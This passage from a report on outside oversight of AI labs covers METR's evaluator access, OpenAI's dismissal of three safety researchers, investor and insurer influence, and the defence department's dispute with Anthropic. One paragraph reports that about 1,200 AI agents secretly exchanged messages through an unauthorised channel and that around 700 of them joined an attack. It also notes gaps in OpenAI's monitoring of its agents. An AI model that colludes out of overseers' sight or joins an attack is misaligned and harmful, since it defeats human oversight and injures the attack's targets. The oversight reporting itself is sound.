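Amodei presented Anthropic's best-known delays, those of the Mythos release and the autumn training run, as the company's decisions. The trust could have influenced them through its directors without outsiders noticing, but neither delay is good evidence that the trust can stop a model against management's wishes.

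### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators such as METR want labs to be careful, but they usually need a lab's permission to examine its unreleased models. METR has said it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models. Not being paid gives it less reason to be lenient, but it still depends on labs for access and sometimes for permission to publish. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text.

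OpenAI brought in METR after the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published their investigation on August 26, 2026, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The investigations showed that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that around 700 of them later took part in the attack.

OpenAI's voluntary safety framework commits the company to working with outsiders on evaluations and safeguard tests. In May 2026 it published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and the European rules, under which it only "may solicit and obtain input". As at Anthropic, the text that California can enforce omits the stronger commitment.

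If a law placed evaluators inside labs, as Amodei proposes, the evaluators would no longer need an invitation from the labs. Under the White House accord, companies still choose their own auditors.

In October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI had started expanding its monitoring soon after the July attack, so it is hard to tell how much METR's work contributed.

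### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Even an evaluator with good access needs a lab's staff to explain what it is looking at. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said "talking to METR was my job" and believed the real reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

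The three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that they feared how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. They also said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI promised to finish contracts with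 outside assessors and to place some of them inside the company.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. A lab has legitimate secrets, some of them dangerous, and a researcher could break a sensible rule while trying to make AI safer. Either way, the dismissals may affect other staff. If employees do not know which disclosure broke the rules, they have reason to tell evaluators less than the rules allow. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator thezvi expected this loss of trust however OpenAI handled the matter.

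SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the problem, but it does not list private evaluators. OpenAI could reduce uncertainty about what staff may tell an assessor by specifying this in its new contracts.

### Investors, shareholders and insurers

Investors give frontier labs far more money than public funders give university scientists, so they could impose strong conditions. But the Japanese group SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, used its money to press the company to restructure. In 2025 it disclosed that a planned investment of up to $40 billion could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete the restructuring by the end of the year. The attorneys general, who were not funders, obtained the safety terms.

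Some investors openly oppose strict rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and its founders gave $50 million to the political group Leading the Future, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The group opposes regulations that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", though its spokesperson says it wants a strong national framework.

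Frontier AI labs could easily replace an investor who wanted more caution. An August report cited by the Los Angeles Times put venture capital for California's AI industry in 2026 at $366 billion, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. A $5 billion offer to one of them, on condition that it train models more slowly, would equal less than 3% of the two companies' share. Several large investors acting together would have more influence. Investment contracts are mostly private, so some may contain safety terms that outsiders have not seen.

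Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 gave investors more information, including early disclosure of its delayed training run. It also means shareholders can sell if they dislike a delay. They may eventually propose resolutions on safety, but by early December the company had been public for only a few weeks. At Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders hold shares with extra votes, so they can defeat a resolution even if most other shareholders support it.

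Insurers could refuse to cover a lab without adequate safeguards. Many have instead excluded generative AI from their general liability policies. An exclusion gives the lab some reason to be careful, because it must pay for more of its own accidents, but an insurer that carries none of the risk has no reason to inspect the lab.

### The US defence department and Anthropic

A large customer can also use its money to weaken a lab's restrictions. In February 2026 the US defence department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which can stop defence contractors from using its products in their military work. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic sued, and that spring a judge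 in San Francisco temporarily blocked some of the measures, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend another.

The department had a legitimate interest in keeping a supplier from deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. It also had other suppliers. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department and said the agreement included similar limits. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed that contract.

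Anthropic could afford to lose the department's business. It earned nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*, and the contract was worth at most $200 million, about 4% of that. The supply-chain label was a greater threat because it could drive away other customers. Anthropic's other revenue allowed it to keep its restrictions, but would also have allowed it to refuse a customer of the same size who asked for more caution.
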